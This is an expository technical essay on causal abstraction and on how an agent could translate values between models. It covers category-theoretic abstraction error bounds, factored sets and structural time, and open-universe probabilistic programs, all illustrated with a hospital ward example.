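A constructive abstraction must be consistent under interventions on every subset of the coarse variables. With 20 coarse variables, that means checking 2²⁰ subsets, which is more than a million. Lorenz and Tull define a stronger notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse mechanism corresponds to a diagram of detailed mechanisms and has its own commuting square. This requires checking only 20 squares and a condition on the graph. Consistency under all the interventions then follows, because commuting squares can be joined into larger commuting squares.

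Each coarse variable has a list of the detailed variables that can influence its group other than through the groups of its coarse causes. The condition on the graph is that no detailed variable is on two lists. If no mechanism involves chance, a weaker condition is enough. Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction works at the level of mechanisms exactly when it meets whichever condition applies.

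Suppose a drug raises the level of a hormone, which makes patients comfortable and sleepy. The coarse model has the drug, comfort and sleep, but not the hormone. The hormone then appears on the lists for both comfort and sleep, so each coarse mechanism needs its own copy of it. If the drug determines the hormone level exactly, the two copies always agree, and the coarse model is a constructive abstraction even though it fails the stricter condition. Englberger and Dhami's repaired definition leaves out cases like this. If the hormone level varies by chance, the copies may differ, and the coarse model won't capture the tendency of comfortable patients to also be the sleepy ones.

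Lorenz and Tull don't know how many useful abstractions are mechanism-level, though Beckers and Halpern's model of the 99 voters is one.

### The ward with discharge

The ward's map τ fits a model whose last variable is comfort. Suppose both models also include discharge, D, which is 1 if the patient goes home that day. Discharge depends on comfort in the old model and on the signals in the new one, where a patient goes home with probability 0.9 if neither signal is high, 0.5 if one is, and 0.1 if both are.

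The square from comfort to discharge commutes only if the old model can give one probability of discharge for comfortable patients and another for uncomfortable ones. For comfortable patients, the probability is 0.9. For uncomfortable patients, it depends on how they were made uncomfortable. Raising one signal leaves a 0.5 chance of discharge, while raising both leaves a 0.1 chance. Both procedures count as do(C=0), so no single probability fits both, and the square does not commute.

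It fails even if nobody intervenes on comfort. Without treatment, one in three uncomfortable patients has two high signals, and uncomfortable patients go home with probability 0.367. With treatment, about one in nineteen has two high signals, and the probability of going home rises to 0.479. A statistician with the coarse data would conclude that treatment affects discharge directly as well as through comfort, although in the nerve model treatment acts only through the signals.

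Englberger and Dhami describe two ways in which merging values can be harmless in a chain like this. The merged values may have the same effects, or they may occur in the same proportions whatever the causes. For the second case, they reverse the direction of the natural transformation. The ward has neither property. The square would commute if we counted the high signals and replaced comfort with a variable that has three grades, but comfort in the old model has only two values.

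How much this matters depends on what the staff value. If they care only about comfort, the pull-back still works. If they care about discharge, or their plans involve causing discomfort, the old model will mislead them, and they would want to know by how much.

### A composable error bound

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) deals with both problems. It first requires the modeller to state how people carry out each coarse intervention. For each value of a coarse variable, an intervention kernel gives the probabilities of the detailed interventions that might have set the variable to that value. If doctors only ever change total cholesterol by prescribing a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, the kernel contains only those diets, and total cholesterol may be an acceptable variable after all.

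Rischel and Weichwald then measure how much the two models disagree under each intervention, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a distance between 0 and 1. If a fair coin decides which model produces an outcome, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about how the coin fell. They define the error of an abstraction as the largest value of this distance over all coarse interventions.

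Suppose a painful procedure on the ward is equally likely to raise the first signal, the second or both. Then do(C=0) leads to discharge with probability ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.367. With this number, the old model's predictions are exactly right for untreated patients and for patients whose comfort someone sets by hand. They are wrong only for treated patients, who go home with probability 0.82 in the new model and 0.799 in the old one. The error of the abstraction is 0.042.

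Rischel and Weichwald's main theorem is that if one abstraction has error e and the next has error e′, the combined abstraction has an error of at most e + e′. This holds because the distance obeys the triangle inequality (going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B) and because applying the same process to two distributions can't move them further apart.

Under other measures of error, the combined error of two simplifications can be far larger than the sum of their separate errors, as Rischel and Weichwald show with an example of two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and together they determine a room's temperature, also on a scale from 1 to 100. The temperature is almost always 1 unless the first air conditioner is at 100, and it tends to be higher still if both are. One simplification deletes the arrow from the second air conditioner to the temperature.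 A further simplification also deletes the arrow from the first. When someone sets both to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used, is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the first and last models is 1.52, far more than the total of 0.61. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, while the last model makes this very unlikely. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps with arbitrarily small divergences can have an arbitrarily large combined divergence. By their own measure, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below the limit of 0.42 set by their sum.

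*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that two models can agree perfectly on the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, yet disagree on the effect of X on Z, so it is not enough to check the links of a causal chain one by one. For example, let X be a coin toss, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. In a second model, Y still copies X, but Z is a separate coin toss. The models agree about the effect of X on Y. They also agree about the effect of setting Y by hand, because Z is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both. But if we set X, Z is always 0 in the first model and still random in the second.

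A bound on probabilities also gives a bound on values. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected utility of any coarse intervention differs between the models by at most 1.18 times the error. For the ward, this bound is about 0.05. If the staff give discharge a utility of 1, the actual difference for treated patients is 0.021. If an agent revised its model ten times, with an error of 0.01 each time, its expected utilities would change by at most 0.12 in total.

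The limit grows with the range of the utilities. For Kinney and Watson's smoker, whose utilities run from −950 to 2,150, an error of 0.042 would allow a difference of about 150. Rischel and Weichwald decline to use a distance that gives more weight to the outcomes that matter, because the modeller would have to decide how much each coarse variable matters before knowing whether it was a good one. They add that someone who knows what the model is for can skip the comparison and judge the actions chosen using it.

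They also consider how far a model is from reality, which the observer's guessing game can measure if the coin chooses between the model and a real experiment. If the new model is within 0.03 of reality by this measure, and the old model is an abstraction of it with error 0.042, then the old model is within 0.072 of reality, and nobody has to repeat the experiments.

### Networks of agents

So far there has been one agent with a series of models. If many agents hold different models at the same time, the translations form a network, which may contain loops. Gabriele D'Acunto and co-authors study this case in several papers, including *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) and *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (2025). They use sheaves, a mathematical tool for checking whether local pieces of information fit together. A sheaf on a network attaches data to each agent and has a rule for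 comparing the data of any two linked agents. An assignment of data to all the agents is consistent if every comparison comes out equal.

Suppose three doctors, Anna, Ben and Carla, each use the nerve model. Anna and Ben match their first signals, as do Ben and Carla, but Carla matches her first signal with Anna's second. Each translation is perfect by the causal condition, because the two signals behave identically. But suppose Anna wants her first signal to be low. If she passes this goal to Ben, he passes it to Carla, and Carla passes it back, it returns as a goal about Anna's second signal. The three doctors can share only goals that treat the two signals alike, such as wanting both to be low.

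Checking any single pair of doctors would not reveal the problem. A sheaf adds a way to find conflicts of this kind, but it doesn't determine which of the three translations is wrong. According to Lorenz and Tull, D'Acunto and co-authors also treat abstractions as natural transformations, but for a certain class of causal models and with a different definition of abstraction, so results from one approach don't automatically carry over to the other.

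### Verdict on the seven obstructions

This work removes only one obstruction, inexact fit, at least for finite models without loops. Rischel and Weichwald supply the definition and the theorem, and the ward with discharge is a worked example of translating a value with a known loss of accuracy. Lorenz and Tull treat only exact abstractions and leave approximate ones to later work. An agent also can't tell from the bound whether a mismatch is a mistake in the old model or a distinction worth keeping.

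Category theory only restates the problem of deterministic overlap. Englberger and Dhami discuss neural networks that store three concepts in a two-dimensional space, so nobody can set all three independently. For such cases, they propose a looser kind of functor with a map from combinations of settings to the states that are possible. In the ward example, somebody would still have to decide which state a patient is in when C is set to 1 and both signals are set to high, and any choice is consistent with the formalism.

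The same goes for dependence on process. A string diagram in which a patient signs and then has treatment differs from one in which the treatment comes first. But the functor turns each diagram into a matrix, and the commuting squares compare only matrices. Lorenz and Tull also define what it means to carry out one intervention after another, and for interventions on different variables the order makes no difference to the result. (Causal spaces, which replace graphs with measure theory, can represent processes in continuous time.)

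Feedback remains an unsolved problem because all of these frameworks assume that the arrows form no loops. Lorenz and Tull suggest feeding the outputs of all the mechanisms back in as inputs and adding up the states that the mechanisms leave unchanged. A model without loops has exactly one such state for each setting of the inputs. The ward's loops between calm staff and comfortable patients have either two such states or none, so the method detects the problem, but how to handle it is still undecided.

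Lorenz and Tull's definition at least exposes the failure when the thing valued has no counterpart. It requires τ to reach every value of every coarse variable, so nobody can keep the four humours in the model by declaring them permanently in balance. The staff have to remove the humours from the old model first, and the theory doesn't help them decide what their utility function should be afterwards.

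As for variable choice, the map that identifies comfort with small pupils passes even the mechanism-level test if the models include only treatment and comfort. It fails once discharge is added, because eye drops that shrink the pupils don't send anyone home. Every further variable that the old model connects to comfort provides another such test. But the tests are only as reliable as the old model, and τ itself failed the discharge test. Nobody has formalized a changing population in this framework either. Each model starts from a signature, a fixed list of variables and mechanisms that someone has to write down before the model can be drawn.

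## Can cause and time be defined without a given list of variables?

We can start from a set of possible worlds and count every property of a world as a variable, instead of listing the variables in advance. Garrabrant (2021) took this approach in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* because he thought Judea Pearl's methods for finding causes in data assume too much. With those methods, we can often infer from statistics which variables influence which, but someone has to supply the variables first. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from variables that don't match the causes of the illness.

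If every property is a variable, many variables are functions of one another. On the ward, comfort and "exactly one signal is high" are both functions of the two signals. Causal graphs handle this deterministic overlap badly.

### A mean that no causal graph fits

A causal graph shows which variables cause which and which are independent. The rule for reading independence off the arrows is called d-separation. Roughly, two variables are independent given a third if the third blocks every route information could take between them. A graph fits a probability distribution perfectly if the independences d-separation gives are exactly those in the distribution.

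Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, prove that some very simple distributions have no such graph. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus some independent noise. Three facts hold:

1. X and Z are independent given Y, because the list affects Z only through the mean.
2. Y and Z are independent given X, because the list already fixes the mean.
3. Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

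But d-separation satisfies the intersection axiom: if a graph separates Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X, then it separates Z from X and Y together. A graph that showed the first two facts must therefore contradict the third.

The obvious graph, X → Y → Z, captures everything except the second fact. A defender of graphs could reasonably keep it and accept one missing independence. But this is a problem for anyone inferring the graph from data, because the usual methods assume that the graph shows every independence. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest that this is why work on causal abstraction puts coarse and detailed variables, which don't fit in one graph, in separate models connected by a map such as τ.

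### Factors and histories

A factored set is a set of possible worlds written as a product of independent factors. Each factor has finitely many values, and a world consists of one value for each factor. A probability distribution factorizes over the set if the probability of every world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. A variable is any function of the world, and a derived variable is a function of another variable. For example, the mean of a list of numbers is derived from the list.

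Garrabrant's original version starts with only a set of worlds and looks for the factors. A factor is a way of sorting the worlds into groups, and a set of factors is a factorization if choosing one group from each factor always picks out exactly one world. For example, we can factor the worlds 0, 1, 2 and 3 into "small or large" and "even or odd". Four worlds have four factorizations, counting the one with a single four-valued factor, and sixteen worlds have 181,880,899,201.

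The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are two coin flips, the history of the first coin's result is the first flip, and the history of whether the coins match is both flips.

Histories are harder to define once we condition on an event. Suppose we learn that the coins match. Either coin now reveals the first coin's result, so there are two sets of one coin that determine it and no smallest set. The definition therefore has two requirements. A set of factors J generates X given an event E if

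- within E, the factors in J determine X, and
- E contains every combination of a setting that it allows for J with a setting that it allows for the remaining factors.

"The coins match" allows two heads or two tails, but not one of each. Neither coin alone meets the second requirement, so the history of the first coin, given a match, is both coins. This requirement ensures that the factors shared by any two generating sets also form a generating set. There is therefore always a smallest generating set, which is the conditional history H(X | E).

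Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. They are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their conditional histories have no factor in common. In structural time, X is before Y if X's history, H(X), is contained in H(Y), and strictly before Y if H(Y) also has a factor that H(X) lacks. If X is before Y and we learned the values of the factors one at a time, in any order, we would know X by the time we knew Y.

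### The ward with five factors

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set. For each variable, they create a factor for each combination of values that its direct causes can take. Each factor represents the value the variable would take if its causes had those values. The variable takes its value from the factor that matches its causes' actual values. For the variables in the graph, structural independence is equivalent to d-separation, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other.

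In the ward's nerve model, treatment T has no causes, so it needs only one factor. Each signal has one cause with two values, so it needs two factors. N₁⁰ is the level the first signal would have without treatment, and N₁¹ is the level it would have with treatment. The second signal's factors are defined in the same way. The model therefore has five factors with two values each, which gives 32 worlds.

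| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Treatment, T | T |
| First signal, N₁ | T, N₁⁰, N₁¹ |
| Both signals, (N₁, N₂) | T, N₁⁰, N₁¹, N₂⁰, N₂¹ |
| Comfort, C | T, N₁⁰, N₁¹, N₂⁰, N₂¹ |

Treatment is strictly before each signal, and each signal is strictly before comfort. The two signals share the factor T, so they are dependent. Given that the patient is untreated, the signals' histories shrink to N₁⁰ and N₂⁰, so the signals are independent given treatment, as the model requires.

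Comfort and the pair of signals have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other. A causal graph containing both would need an arrow from the signals to comfort, as though the signals came first and produced comfort. The factored set needs no arrow between the two levels, because both variables are functions of the same worlds.

The factored set also accounts for the three facts about the mean. Suppose a nurse records on the patient's chart whether the patient is comfortable, and sometimes gets it wrong. This adds two factors, one for what she would write about a comfortable patient and one for an uncomfortable patient. Comfort now corresponds to the mean, and the chart entry to the mean's effect. Given both signals, comfort is fixed, so its history is empty and can't overlap with any other. Given that the patient is uncomfortable, the signals depend only on the original five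 factors and the entry depends only on one of the new ones. Without conditioning, the entry's history includes all seven factors, so it overlaps with the signals' history.

So every graph has a matching factored set, but some factored sets have no matching graph.

### Independence in every distribution

The main theorem of the 2024 paper is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the set. Independence in only some of these distributions is not structural. For example, if we toss two fair coins, the first coin's result is independent of whether the coins match. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match is slightly more likely when the first coin shows heads. (The paper biases the first coin instead, but that leaves the independence intact.) The first coin's result and whether the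 coins match are not structurally independent, because their histories overlap.

Half of the proof is short. Let A and B be events whose histories given E are disjoint, and let J be the history of A. By the second requirement, E splits into a part that concerns J and a part that concerns the other factors, and conditioning on E creates no link between the two parts. The probabilities then satisfy

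P(A and E) × P(B and E) = P(A and B and E) × P(E)

because each side is a product of the same four numbers: the probabilities of A-and-E and of E on the factors in J, and those of B-and-E and of E on the rest. This equation is the definition of independence given E.

For the other half, suppose that A and B are independent in every factorizing distribution. We have to show that no factor matters to both. Take two distributions P and Q that differ only in one factor. Their average also factorizes, so A and B are independent under the average as well. Leaving E out for simplicity, we can write out the three independence equations and cancel terms, which leaves

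(P(A) − Q(A)) × (P(B) − Q(B)) = 0

Changing the factor from P to Q therefore can't alter the probabilities of both events. Nor can it alter A's probability for one pair of distributions and B's for another. If one pair alters A's probability, so do all sufficiently similar pairs, and none of those can alter B's. The change in B's probability is a polynomial, so if it is zero for all those pairs, it is zero for every pair. A factor that can affect A's probability therefore can't affect B's. The proof then shows that an event's history consists of exactly the factors that can affect its probability.

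The theorem holds for every function of the world, including functions nobody has named. In that sense, we can define cause and time without a list of variables, but we still need a list of factors.

### Finding time in two bits

Garrabrant hoped that the factors could be inferred from data, and his simplest example uses two binary variables. Suppose a noisy line carries bits and flips each one with probability 0.2. The input bit is 1 with probability 0.3. An observer has the following table but doesn't know which bit is the input.

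| X | Y | Probability | Do the bits differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | no |

X and Y are dependent, but Pearl's method cannot determine from these two variables alone whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Garrabrant also considers V, which records whether the bits differ. V is independent of X, because the bits differ 20% of the time whether X is 0 or 1. V is not independent of Y, because the bits differ 37% of the time when Y is 1 and 10% of the time when Y is 0.

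We can compute X from Y and V, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V). But X and V are independent, so H(X) and H(V) share no factors, and all of H(X) must be in H(Y). The same argument with X and V swapped shows that all of H(V) is in H(Y) too. V isn't constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor, which H(X) lacks. Therefore X is strictly before Y, and X must be the input. This is true in every factored set that matches the data, including those with hidden factors.

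If a second noisy line passes Y on as a third bit, the method recovers the whole order. Pearl's method, given just the three bits, can't tell whether the chain runs forwards or backwards, or whether the middle bit causes the other two. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) gives a version for ordinary numbers. If each variable has some noise of its own and V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, then V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in the causal graph.

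All these arguments assume that the independences in the data are not coincidences. We could produce the table above in the opposite order, by drawing Y first and then drawing X with probabilities chosen to fit, but almost any small change to those probabilities would make X and V dependent. Mayer makes the assumption explicit by requiring the distribution to be in "general position".

The assumption fails in some ordinary cases. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Each is true half the time, so V is independent of both, however strongly height and age are related. By the argument, X would then be strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, so no factored set matches the data. Garrabrant knew of the problem in the case of four equally likely worlds, and describes it as a major obstacle to using factored sets to find causal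 order among logical statements. He also does not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a claim about time follows from a given set of independence facts.

Some readers have objected that structural time isn't about causation. If a night nurse has read three charts and a day nurse has read those three and seven others, then what the night nurse knows is strictly before what the day nurse knows in structural time, whether she told him, he told her, or they have never spoken. I think the objection is right about the word "cause", and defenders of the framework have partly accepted it. Structural time orders variables by the facts they depend on, which often matches the order of causes but doesn't have to.

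### Interventions and values

The 2024 paper doesn't define intervention or discuss how to transfer a utility function from one factored set to another. The 2021 paper has a limited substitute for intervention, which replaces the values of some of a world's factors with their values in another world. This works for treatment, which is a factor. For other variables, Garrabrant requires that the variable's value determine the value of every factor in its history, and he calls variables that meet this condition counterfactable. Comfort isn't counterfactable, because a comfortable patient may be treated or untreated.

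He also defines a weaker notion, in which a variable X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in X's history are structurally independent of W. Comfort is counterfactable relative to the chart entry, because the nurse is equally likely to make a mistake however the patient became comfortable. It isn't counterfactable relative to discharge, for the same reason that the category theorists' square failed to commute. So although the factored set doesn't specify how to make a patient uncomfortable, we can use it to determine when the method matters.

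The test is too strict in other cases. The first signal isn't counterfactable relative to comfort, because its history includes treatment, which also affects the second signal. Yet in the nerve model, we can set the first signal low unambiguously by setting N₁⁰ and N₁¹ low and leaving T alone. To know which factors to change, however, we have to treat T as a separate cause of N₁, which brings back part of the list of variables.

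Causal spaces have interventions. In *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025), for each group of coordinates, a model includes a rule that gives the probability of every event after someone sets those coordinates. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) extends this to a factual and a counterfactual world side by side. The modeller has to supply these rules, whereas a factored set gets its order from the factors alone.

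The difficult part of translating values is expressing comfort as a function of the 32 worlds. Once that is done, a utility function that depends on comfort is also a function of those worlds, so there is nothing left to translate.

We can try to do better by mapping the new factored set to the old one. The factors in the old ward model are T, comfort without treatment (C⁰) and comfort with treatment (C¹). Let C⁰ mean that both untreated responses are low, and C¹ that both treated responses are low. The histories of T, C⁰ and C¹ in the new model are disjoint, so by the theorem these three variables are independent whatever the probabilities of the new factors are. With the ward's own probabilities, C⁰ and C¹ have the same probabilities as in the old model, and the pull-back preserves expected utility as before.

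This definition of a good translation also accepts τ′, the map that counts untreated patients as comfortable when both signals are high. We only have to redefine C⁰ to mean that both untreated responses are high, which leaves the histories and probabilities unchanged. Constructive abstraction excluded τ′ because τ′ computes comfort partly from treatment. Here comfort has a separate factor for each treatment, so that reason no longer applies, and the factored set does worse than the framework it was meant to improve on.

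Garrabrant makes two suggestions about which concepts are good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could describe the symbol by its number and color, or by an odd concept like "bleen", meaning either blue and 0 or green and 1. Number and color each depend on one factor, while "bleen" depends on two, so number and color are more primitive. This makes the idea of a natural concept somewhat more precise, but primitiveness is a poor guide to values. Comfort, for example, depends on all five factors of the nerve model, so no variable on the ward is less primitive than it.

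His other suggestion, which he calls vague and rough, is that Y is a good abstraction of X if, given Y, X is independent of everything the agent cares about. By this standard, comfort summarizes the signals well for staff who care about the chart entry but badly for staff who care about discharge. That seems right to me, but to apply the test we must first express what the agent cares about in terms of the new model.

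### Infinitely many worlds

The theorem assumes finitely many worlds, while many physical models have continuous quantities. With infinitely many worlds, even histories may not be well defined. For example, suppose a coin is tossed endlessly and we ask whether only finitely many tosses land heads. No single toss affects the answer, so for each toss there is a generating set that leaves it out. The generating sets therefore have no toss in common, and an empty set of tosses doesn't determine the answer.

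*Countably Factored Spaces*, a LessWrong forum post, extends the framework to infinitely many factors, as long as they can be numbered, and reports that the definitions of history, time and independence still work. Mayer proves the main theorem in a general measure-theoretic setting, but has to fix in advance which events have probability zero.

He shows why with an example that has two continuous factors and a variable Z. Each relevant value of Z leaves four possible worlds, which form a two-by-two grid. By the rule for finite sets, the factors should be independent given Z. But for one choice of parameters, two events, one for each factor, both have probability 0.508 given Z and occur together with probability 0.254, not the 0.258 that independence requires. If we instead put all the probability on the four worlds of a single grid, the factors are independent. No single history fits both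 cases, so in infinite sets a history depends on more than the factors.

Mayer leaves processes in continuous time for later work.

### What becomes of the seven obstructions

Factored sets solve part of the problem of deterministic overlap. Comfort and the signals can share one model, and the theorem gives the correct independences between them. No world contains a comfortable patient with two high signals, so the contradictory setting that caused a problem in the graph cannot arise. Factored sets do not fully settle what it means to set an overlapping variable by hand. The framework has a test for whether this is ambiguous, but no general definition of an intervention.

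Variable choice turns into the choice of factors. Data can narrow this choice, as the two bits show, and that is real progress over a fixed list. But every distribution also fits a factored set with only one factor, in which all variables that aren't constant have the same history and time has no direction. Even with the right factors, τ and τ′ remain tied. (Condensation, a later theory by one of the 2024 paper's authors, approaches the choice of concepts differently.)

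The framework restates dependence on process using Garrabrant's definition of time conditional on an event. Ordinary structural time is the same in every world, so it can't represent one patient signing before treatment and another afterwards. Suppose some doctors ask for consent and treat only patients who agree, while others treat patients whatever they answer. Given a doctor of the first kind, consent is strictly before treatment, but given one of the second kind, the two are independent and neither comes first. This is close to what people care about in consent, but someone still has to pick out the event and write its value into the utility function.

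The approach to feedback is similar. AXRP's podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces it with a game of chess, in which my move depends on my guess about your reply, and your reply depends on my move. Garrabrant suggests treating the guess as a coarser version of what actually happens, so that the guess can come before the move and the reply after it. This may help with agents who predict, but not with the ward's calm staff and comfortable patients. Each variable must have a single value in every world, so somebody has to choose between the loop's two solutions before building the factored set.

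Structural independence has no approximate version to handle inexact fit. Two histories either overlap or they don't, so a very weak dependence counts as much as a strong one. Nobody has formalized a changing population either, except by listing every possible population among the worlds in advance. If the staff keep the four humours by declaring them always in balance, the humours become a constant with an empty history. A constant is independent of everything, including itself, so nothing the staff do could affect it.

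## Can a program serve as a causal model when objects come and go?

A factored set can represent a ward whose patients come and go only if its worlds include every possible population, and the number of worlds grows fast. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2014) describes a model of burglar alarms in an earthquake zone, with one to three geological regions and up to four houses in each. A region may or may not have an earthquake, and a house may have a burglary, an alarm, both or neither. That gives 682 possible states for a single region and 317,680,374 possible worlds in all. Yet a program that generates these worlds needs only a few lines. It draws the number of regions, then the number of houses in each, and then whether each possible earthquake, burglary and alarm occurs.

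### The radar operator's problem

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced *BLOG*, a language for writing such programs. Their best-known example is a radar screen showing identical blips. An aircraft may fail to produce a blip, and some blips are false alarms, so five blips could come from three, five or twenty aircraft.

Most probability models make two assumptions that rule this situation out. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) lists them as the closed world assumption (we know all the objects in advance) and the unique names assumption (different names refer to different objects). Russell illustrates both with a database that records Bill as the father of William and of Junior. Under these assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he has at least one, because William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children missing from the database.

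BLOG drops both assumptions. A BLOG program contains number statements, which add a random number of objects to the world. In Russell's version of the radar program, a random number of aircraft enter at each time step, each aircraft in flight may leave, and each one that remains produces a blip with some probability. Every object has a record of its origin, such as "the third house in the second region". Because of these records, each world can arise in only one way, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the random draws that built it.

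The approach works on real data. A program called NET-VISA looks for nuclear tests in seismic signals, where the unknown objects are earthquakes and explosions. Russell reports that in 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%.

Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, want a model that can not only infer how many aircraft there are but also answer causal questions, such as whether, given the blips on the screen, at least two aircraft would have been dangerously close to each other if there had been five more. A model with variables for only ten aircraft cannot represent an eleventh. The operator could write a second model with fifteen, but she would need a rule for what carries over from the first, and another model for each further number she asked about. She could instead start with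 a thousand slots and mark most of them empty, but that model could not represent more than a thousand aircraft.

### Interventions as blocked writes

A simulation model is a causal model given as a program that writes out the values of variables as it runs. *From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines an intervention on such a program as setting the chosen variables to their new values before it starts and blocking every later instruction that would change them. The rest of the program runs as usual, and we read off the values when it stops.

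With structural equations, we would instead look for values that satisfy all the altered equations at once. The two procedures can give different answers. In an example that Icard uses, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. Each checks once, gets ready and then leaves without checking again. A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, B and C are 1 if Bea and Cam go, and D and E are 1 if they intend to. All five start at 0, and the program has four steps:

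1. Set D to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't going (A is 1, C is 0).
2. Set E to 1 if Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't going (A is 1, B is 0).
3. Copy the value of D into B.
4. Copy the value of E into C.

If we set A to 1, both neighbours form the intention and go. If we set both A and B to 1, B is already 1 at the second step, so E stays at 0 and Cam stays at home.

This breaks a law called composition, which holds that if doing A would bring about both B and C, then doing A and B together would bring about C. Structural equations obey this law because a solution with A set to 1 is still a solution when we also fix B at the value it already had.

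One objection is that B stands for two different events, Bea being on her way when Cam looks and Bea going in the end. Using a separate variable for each time would restore the law. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, accept this but think that always requiring it is too strict, especially since we often can't see inside a program. For example, an image generator might draw clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. This is a fair defence of the framework as a description of how such programs behave. The objection seems stronger for translating values, because an agent that wants Bea to go has to know which of the two events it wants.

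A program can test whether someone is holding a variable fixed by trying to change the variable and checking whether the change took effect. The programmer can then assign a separate, arbitrary result to each intervention. Ibeling and Icard use this trick to prove that, beyond ordinary logic, the only causal law that holds for programs in general is that a variable we set has the value we set it to. (Programs that involve no chance and always stop also give exactly one result.) If an agent's new model could be any program, passing tests under a thousand interventions wouldn't guarantee that a map τ would pass under the next one.

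A program may also never stop, which is why no general method can decide whether a program makes a what-if claim true. Icard allows programs that run forever with some probability, such as one simulating a race that ends only when a hare catches a tortoise. The probabilities of the results then add up to less than 1, and expected utility is undefined until someone assigns a utility to an endless run.

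### Programs that obey the laws of equations

The 2019 paper identifies a class of programs that do obey the usual laws, by matching them with structural equations. Both kinds of model have infinitely many variables. One variable might be "the position of the 77th aircraft", which has the special value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft.

A time map assigns each variable a whole number, its time, and a variable's equation may use only variables with earlier times. It can use any number of these, so the number of comfortable patients can be a variable even on a ward with no maximum size. We can work out the values in order of time, so the equations have exactly one solution. The equations must also be computable, meaning that a single program can calculate any variable from the earlier ones.

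The time map excludes some sets of claims that seem consistent. Suppose that X₂ determines X₁, X₃ determines X₂, and so on without end. Any finite number of these claims can be true together, but they can't all be true, because X₁ would then have infinitely many earlier causes. Times are whole numbers, and only finitely many whole numbers come before any given one.

The matching programs, which the paper calls monotone simulations, meet four conditions:

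- They write each variable once and never change it.
- They give every variable a value under every computable intervention.
- Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Some computable time map puts every cause before its effects.

The program about Alf fails the third condition. Bea goes anyway once Alf is in trouble, but setting B to 1 by hand keeps Cam at home.

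In their main theorem, Ibeling and Icard prove that every model of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind, which gives the same values under every computable intervention. To turn equations into a program, we write a routine that calculates one variable. It stops at once if the variable already has a value, and it calls itself on any earlier variable it needs. The program applies this routine to the first variable, then the second, and so on forever. To turn a program into equations, we define each variable X in terms of the others by holding them at the values supplied, running the program until it writes X, and taking that value. By the third condition, X gets the same value as it would in an ordinary run.

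The theorem means that both kinds of model obey the same laws. Ibeling and Icard start with the weak laws for programs that always give one result, then add composition and a rule against causal cycles. They prove that these laws are complete, meaning that every statement in their formal language that holds in all of these models follows from the laws. A well-known algorithm for working out causal effects from data relies on no counterfactual principles beyond these, which supports treating the programs as genuine causal models.

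Allowing infinitely many variables also doesn't make it harder to check whether a finite set of what-if claims can be true together. The problem is NP-complete, as it is for finite models. A proposed solution is therefore easy to verify, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A finite set of claims mentions only finitely many variables, so a solution only has to put those in order and give their values under the interventions mentioned.

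X causally influences Y if changing X changes Y under some setting of the other variables. A computer can search through the settings one by one, and it will eventually find such a setting if X influences Y, but the search will never end if X doesn't. Icard proves a version of this for direct causes. Suppose a program applies some calculation to X₁ and writes the result to X₂. X₁ is a cause of X₂ unless the calculation always gives the same result, and no algorithm can decide that for every calculation. A check that goes through a model one mechanism at a time, like the one in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, may therefore have no complete list of arrows to work from.

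The 2019 theorems also leave out probability by holding all random choices fixed. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, had shown how to include it for programs in general. The program reads its random choices from an endless tape of coin flips, and the probability of a what-if claim is the share of possible tapes on which the claim is true. A larger limitation is that the 2019 formal language can't express "all" or "at least two", so it can't express the paper's motivating question about five more aircraft, though a program could answer it by running.

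### A ward with random admissions

Icard shows how such a program would run. Students arrive for an exam, mostly without pencils. There are some spares, but if there are too few for everyone who needs one, nobody gets any. Suppose all the students turn out to be prepared, and we want to know whether they all would have been if five more had come. They would if somebody makes sure that there are as many spares as students, but probably not if the number of spares is a matter of luck. The program first uses the observation that everyone is prepared to revise the odds of these two explanations, then adds five students and runs forward. If somebody supplies the pencils half the time, and luck otherwise provides enough one time in ten, the observation raises the probability of a supplier from 0.5 to 0.91.

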